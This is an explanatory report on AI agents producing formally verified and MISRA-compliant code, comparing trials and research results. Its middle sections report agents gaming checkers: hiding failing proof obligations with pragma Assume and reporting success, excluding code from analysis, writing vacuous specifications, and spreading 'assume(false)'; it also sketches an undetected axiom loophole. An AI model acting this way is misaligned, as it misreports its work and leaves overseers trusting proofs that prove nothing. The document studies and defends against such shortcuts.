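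The largest claim of these months came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved security properties of the code that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof covers the compiled program, which removes the need to trust the compiler, and that people reviewed the 1% of the code that an agent had flagged. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that readers have to trust. The proof also has the same boundary problem as memcp, because it relies on unproved contracts for the low-level cryptography, as memcp does for SQLite. To test their method, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the altered versions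 no longer had the required properties.

### Why did agents do better than in April?

In April, an agent working alone had proved almost none of the drone service to Silver, but by August another proved the ordinary parts of memcp on its first pass. Better models, better skill files and easier code could each have contributed, since AdaCore changed all three between the trials.

memcp was probably easier to prove. It mostly handles text and structured data, and it had none of the drone service's deeply nested geometry. But easier code can't explain the whole change, because the rover's filter in July was also full of floating-point arithmetic, and the agent proved it to Silver in four hours. It did have some help. Aiello had first asked for narrower numeric types, and he had rejected the agent's initial plan for handling the filter's limits.

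The agent in the rover trial also used AdaCore's skill file, which grew out of the drone trial, so the Silver proof was unaided only during the run. The memcp results suggest that agents depended on such instructions. In August the agent failed at hidden state and resource release, and AdaCore added guidance on these to the skill file only afterwards. Both features are also rare in public code, so the model may have seen too few examples of them as well as lacking instructions.

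Access to the prover also matters. At a conference in May, Amazon Web Services (2026) described using Claude Opus 4.6 in two stages to work on proofs about post-quantum cryptography in HOL Light, an interactive theorem prover. At first Claude drafted the proofs and an engineer corrected them, which took two weeks for one pair of routines. After the engineer connected Claude directly to the prover, another routine took one week. The model was the same in both stages, but the routines differed and the engineer still steered the work, so the connection may not explain all of the gain.

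Aiello gives much of the credit to the models and calls the progress since the start of the year "breathtaking". Better models are probably part of the explanation, since scores on other proof tasks rose quickly. His trials can't show how much they contributed, because he does not name the models he used and did not run an old and a new one on the same code.

For full functional proof, it is less clear that anything changed after April. In March, Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) had already reported that agents using Claude Opus 4.6 specified, wrote and proved about 50 textbook data structures and algorithms in F*, another language for verified programs. The work took a few weeks and produced more than 100,000 lines, and the researcher in charge gave instructions only in plain English. Kruskal's algorithm and sorting are tasks of the same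 kind, so AdaCore's agents might have managed some of the autumn proofs in the spring if they had been asked to.

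## Passing the checker without meeting the intent

A clean report from GNATprove or a MISRA analyser can mislead in three ways. The agent may have silenced a check it could not satisfy, the specification may be too weak or wrong, or the code may follow the wording of a rule but miss its purpose. The SPARK projects include real cases of silenced checks and faulty specifications, but there is less evidence for MISRA C.

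### Silenced checks

secunet's agent silenced checks during its first attempt at ML-KEM, the standard post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a secret key. Some proof obligations kept failing, so the agent covered them with pragma Assume, which GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. According to Philipp, human review caught it. The skill file now forbids using pragma Assume to hide an obligation that fails because of weak code or contracts.

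The rule stopped the assumptions, but the agent then set SPARK_Mode to Off in many places, which excludes the code from analysis. This can be worse than an assumption, because GNATprove then assumes a subprogram's whole contract without proving it, rather than just one stated fact. secunet could not ban the setting outright, because code that handles network sockets needs it. The company enforces its rule through the skill file's text and human review, with no automatic check.

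In AdaCore's drone trial, the agent filled the code with pragma Annotate justifications for the failed checks. Aiello noticed them and writes that agents are known to take shortcuts when they struggle. Some of the drone code was unprovable because of bugs copied from C++, so some of the justifications may well have hidden real errors.

Aiello responded with the skill file on how to make such proofs succeed, which gives the agent less need for shortcuts. His account doesn't mention banning them. The later proof of memcp contained no assumptions and no checks justified as false positives, but nobody has tested whether the skill file was the reason.

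Models also do this in other languages. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls added assumptions a common pattern of cheating in proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust. In its example, a function loops through a list and returns false at the first number at or above a threshold. The proof needs a loop invariant stating that every number checked so far is below the threshold. The model instead added an assumption after the loop that all the numbers are below it. The function is correct, so the assumption hid no bug, but Verus would have accepted the same line after a loop that skipped half the list.

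A list of forbidden words will not catch every shortcut. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives examples in which a proof imports Verus's "admit" command under another name or hides an assumption in a macro. In SPARK, a similar loophole is the kind of axiom that Aiello used for the sine function. This declaration could stand in for the missing precondition of the doubling procedure:

```ada
procedure Room_For_Two (Value : Natural)
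  with Ghost, Import, Global => null, Always_Terminates,
       Post => Value <= Natural'Last - 2;
```

The procedure has no body, so GNATprove assumes its postcondition holds without proving it. A call to Room_For_Two (Twice) just before the addition would make the overflow check pass, although the program could still overflow. The text contains no Assume, Annotate or SPARK_Mode. Neither secunet nor AdaCore reports an agent misusing an axiom in this way.

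### Proofs that missed the requirement

Two defects in secunet's collection survived the proof although the agent had silenced nothing. One was in FrodoKEM, whose encoder packs a message into a table of numbers called coefficients. The number of message bits per coefficient depends on the size of the scheme, but the agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest size.

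GNATprove correctly proved that the encoder had no run-time errors, and the code passed the known-answer tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the defect.

The proof did not cover the encoder's result, although Philipp presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. A functional contract might have exposed the mistake, unless the agent had also written "two bits" into it.

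The other defect was in SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. After two computers have agreed on a shared secret K, each derives its encryption keys with a hash function. The standard defines each key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ joins the pieces, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that differs from key to key. The agent's code computed

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

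Swapping two inputs of a hash function produces a different key. The opening handshake still seemed to work, because the key exchange and the server's signature depend only on the exchange hash, H. When secunet connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

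GNATprove had proved every obligation in the SSH code. No contract stated the order of the fields, so no obligation covered it.

### A sort that does not sort

A contract can also be present, look sensible and still allow a useless program. The following procedure is supposed to sort an array of integers:

```ada
procedure Sort (A : in out Int_Array)
  with Post =>
    (for all I in A'Range =>
       (for all J in I .. A'Last => A (I) <= A (J)))
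is
begin
   A := (others => 0);
end Sort;
```

The postcondition requires that no element is larger than any element after it. The procedure meets this by overwriting the whole array with zeros, and GNATprove can prove that the postcondition holds. GNATprove would probably warn that the procedure never reads the original contents, but a warning does not make the proof fail, and the agent in the memcp project ignored 148 warnings.

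The contract must also connect the result with the input. Requiring every element of the result to occur somewhere in the original array is not enough. For the input 3, 1, 3, that would still allow 1, 1, 1. The contract has to require that each value occurs equally often before and after, so that the result is a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input:

```ada
  with Post =>
    (for all I in A'Range =>
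       (for all J in I .. A'Last => A (I) <= A (J)))
    and then
    (for all V in Integer =>
       Count (A, V) = Count (A'Old, V))
```

Count is a ghost function that returns how many times a value occurs in an array, and A'Old is the array before the call. For the input 3, 1, 3, the only result that satisfies both conditions is 1, 3, 3.

The second condition makes the proof much harder. A typical sorting algorithm swaps elements, so the proof needs a lemma that a swap leaves every count unchanged and a loop invariant that the counts still match those of the original array. An agent that writes its own contracts and stops when GNATprove reports no unproved checks can finish with less work by choosing the weaker contract.

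### Following the wording of a MISRA rule

Rule 17.7 of MISRA C requires a program to use the value that a function returns. Programmers who don't need the value can convert it explicitly to void, C's type for "no value". MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 17.7* recommends this, and the company's checker accepts it. Suppose a function stores a new limit for a vehicle's brakes and returns false if the memory cannot be written:

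```c
(void)save_brake_limit(40U);
```

This line satisfies Rule 17.7. But if the write fails, the program carries on with the old limit, and nothing reports the problem. Directive 4.7, which MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.7* also quotes, says that if a function returns error information, the program must test it:

```c
if (!save_brake_limit(40U))
{
    enter_safe_mode();
}
```

An analyser may miss the difference. MathWorks describes its check for Directive 4.7 as covering calls to certain standard functions, so it might not cover a project's own save_brake_limit. IAR splits the directive into several checks. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_a* reports a call to the memory allocator malloc if the program discards the result, but not if the program stores the result in a variable and never tests it. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_c* reports results that a program stores without testing.

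Even a real test of the value may not be enough, since the code that handles the error could be empty. In the MISRA forum thread *Dir 4.7 Unclear exactly what the critera is*, bprog (2019) complains that the directive's wording is misleading about what counts as handling an error. The answer just before bprog's post leaves that to the project's development process and says manual review must ultimately decide whether the code handles errors as intended.

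The brake example is an illustration, and none of the MISRA experiments from 2025 and 2026 reports how often models use such casts. Human developers do use them. Bollapalli (2025), in *fix(common): ignore the unused function return value*, cleared a Rule 17.7 violation in Trusted Firmware by casting the call to void. In the commit message, Bollapalli gives the rule as the reason but does not explain why the program can ignore the value, though ignoring it may have been safe. Models are trained on public code that contains fixes like this one.

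The closest case with a model comes from Umer's repair test, in which Meta AI cleared a violation from the analyser's report by returning an otherwise unused checksum as the program's exit status. Other programs could then no longer use the exit status to check whether the run had succeeded, as they normally would.

Bagnara and colleagues warn that analysis tools can make it possible to obey the letter of MISRA C but not its spirit. Rule 9.1 forbids reading a local variable before it has a value. A sophisticated analyser can verify compliance even when the assignments are scattered across nested loops and switch statements, but a reviewer who has to confirm the result and check that each initial value is correct may not be able to follow the code. They prefer a simpler check that accepts only code in which the initialisation is obvious. Their argument matters more when an agent writes the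 code, because an agent can keep rearranging it until it passes the analyser, whether or not a person can still read it.

### When a workaround becomes a habit

An agent can discover a workaround during a task, when the proof keeps failing and a shortcut would produce a clean report. Both the secunet and the AdaCore episodes fit this description. Training could cause a more lasting problem, because a model trained on a checker's verdicts becomes more likely to produce whatever the checker accepted. If the checker accepted assumptions, the model may use them from the start in new tasks.

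*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) reports a workaround that spread without any training of the model's weights. The system used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to translate Dafny programs into Rust that Verus could check. It added translations that passed to a collection and gave the model a random selection of them as examples in the next round, so that the system could learn from its own successes.

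Aggarwal and colleagues ran the system on 100 programs without its filter for bad translations. One early translation contained the statement "assume(false)", which makes Verus accept whatever follows it. That translation counted as a success and became an example for later ones, and before long the model was using the statement in every program. When the researchers blocked it, the system passed the checker in other ways, such as writing trivial specifications or using a rare debugging option that permits infinite loops, since a function that never returns satisfies any postcondition.

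The complete filter has three parts. Fixed rules reject known shortcuts such as "assume(false)". A model compares each translation with the Dafny original and rejects it if the purpose or the algorithm has changed. Another model then tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the trivial program, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation. For the sorting contract above, this test would quickly find the array of zeros.

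By the end, the system had collected 247 accepted translations. It had also collected 579 pairs of a specification and a trivial program that satisfied it, so weak specifications were common.

secunet's skill file could spread a workaround in the same way. After each project, the agent recorded what it had learned there, and the next project started from the updated file. If the agent had recorded that pragma Assume clears a stubborn check, later sessions would have begun with that advice. Human review led to the opposite entry, a ban.

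The evidence from training that changes the model itself is limited but less alarming. *Re:Form* (2025) trained models on Dafny with reinforcement learning and examined 115 failures. Only 4 were blatant cheating, with trivial specifications. The largest group, 60, had specifications that were too weak, and Dafny could not verify the other 51. Without the same analysis of the model before training, these numbers cannot show whether training made weak specifications more or less common.

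CertiCoder trained models on the results of MISRA checks. The functional correctness of their code generally didn't change, so there is no sign that they learned to write compliant but useless programs. Nobody has published a comparable test for SPARK, and the companies that developed the models used at secunet and AdaCore don't disclose enough about their training to determine where the agents' shortcuts came from.

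### How often models weaken a specification

The closest measurement for C comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026). VeriFast is a tool that proves properties of C programs using contracts and annotations. The researchers asked three models to add whatever contracts and annotations were missing from 303 functions. Each function came in three versions, one describing its purpose in ordinary language and two with formal contracts. The researchers compared the resulting 2,727 answers with the input by hand.

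| What the model did to the contract | Description in ordinary language | Formal contracts given |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the meaning | 649 | 1,726 |
| Made it stronger | 103 | 43 |
| Made it weaker | 114 | 2 |
| Changed it in another way | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 909 | 1,818 |

Overall, the models weakened 4% of the contracts. The rate was 12.5% when the model had to write a contract from a description in ordinary language, and about 0.1% when it was given a formal contract. Most of the weakening therefore happened while translating descriptions into logic, and there was little sign that models tampered with contracts they were given. The 12.5% is approximate because ordinary language is ambiguous, and the researchers often disagreed at first about how to classify the answers based on descriptions.

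The models also changed the code's behaviour in 9% of answers, by the researchers' count. More than half of these were compiler errors, such as references to files that don't exist, and would not have passed any check.

The study is probably weak evidence of how agents behave after their proofs fail. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are old by now. Each model answered once, whereas secunet's agent used assumptions only after its proofs had failed. The study's percentages also cover all the answers, although VeriFast verified only 31% of them.

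In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another group's method for producing Python code through Dafny. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a function or condition defined in the separate specification.

These figures show that a program can be "verified" without much being proved about it, but they don't show that the model was avoiding work. The example program in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model copied its form. A postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate definition, so the 1.9% figure understates how many programs had a useful one.

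Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which requires such a reference and produces Rust code. Among the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

The researchers also examined the contracts of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program to check whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and they compared the preconditions with the intended ones. 535 programs (41%) passed all the checks. So even when the code gave the right results, the contract often did not fully specify them, and GNATprove or Dafny would not detect a later change that broke such code.

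In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), agents wrote specifications for programming-competition problems. Some specifications accepted wrong answers, such as a pair of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for a coprime pair. Agents were less likely to write a correct specification for harder problems.

Specifications written for benchmarks have the same weakness. *A benchmark for vericoding* inspected a random sample of its translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost part of their meaning when a language model translated them, and others came from human-written specifications that were already incomplete.

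Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for SPARK or MISRA C. AdaCore and secunet describe episodes but don't say how many runs had none. To measure a rate for SPARK, a researcher would need to keep every attempt, including abandoned ones, and count added assumptions, justifications, excluded code and weakened contracts. For MISRA C, the researcher would need to read the repairs and judge whether each one removed the hazard or only stopped the checker from reporting it.

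### What each defence catches

Aiello argues in the account of the drone trial that a person needs to carefully review only the specification, meaning the public subprograms and their contracts. A quick look for serious warning signs is enough for the rest, because GNATprove checks that the code has no run-time errors and fulfils its contracts. This would save a lot of work, since the specification is usually much shorter than the code.

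The same trial shows that the quick look has to include justifications and assumptions. These are usually inside the code that Aiello would only skim, and a single one can invalidate the proof. In the case of the two secunet defects, no proved contract for FrodoKEM or SSH covered the number of bits or the order of the fields. A reviewer would have had to notice that something was missing, which is harder than spotting a mistake in a contract.

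Philipp agrees that people's main duty is to check the specification against the standard, but secunet's process also bans assumptions and uses known-answer tests and connections to independent software. Work in other languages has added further defences.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on assumptions and similar constructs | Known ways to silence a check | New ways, and weak contracts |
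| Restoring the original contracts before the proof | Contracts that the agent weakened | Mistakes already in the original |
| Known-answer tests | Wrong results for the published inputs | Inputs and settings without a published answer |
| Connecting to independent software | Misread standards that affect what the programs exchange | Code that an ordinary connection never runs |
| A search for trivial solutions | Contracts that a useless program can satisfy | Contracts with subtler gaps |
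| Human review | Suspicious constructs and contracts that misstate the requirement | Omissions, and details in a large amount of code |

Automatic checks work best when people finalize the specification before the agent starts. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for whole verified projects, restores everything outside the marked gaps before grading, so an agent gains nothing by weakening a specification or deleting a proof obligation. The grader also checks for less obvious tricks, such as redefining "less than or equal" so that every statement using it is true. At one stage, it rejected 368 results as shortcuts.

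secunet cannot restore the original contracts in this way, because its agent writes them. But it could automate more of its ban. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which tested agents on the interactive provers Rocq and Lean, found that they sometimes tried to cheat in order to report success. Its system recompiles each proof in a clean directory and has the prover list every assumption that the theorem depends on. It then compares this list with the standard library's accepted axioms.

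A SPARK project could likewise keep a list of approved assumptions, justifications and excluded subprograms, and reject any change that adds another until a person approves it. That would allow the socket code to stay outside SPARK without letting the agent exclude anything else. MISRA's deviation procedure already works this way, and a project could also require a written reason for every cast to void that discards a possible error.

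A list of forbidden constructs would have caught secunet's assumptions and its excluded code, but not the SSH defect, which involved no forbidden construct. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test vectors. If the contract had been a formal definition of SSH's key derivation, the swapped fields would have produced an unproved check before the program connected to OpenSSH.
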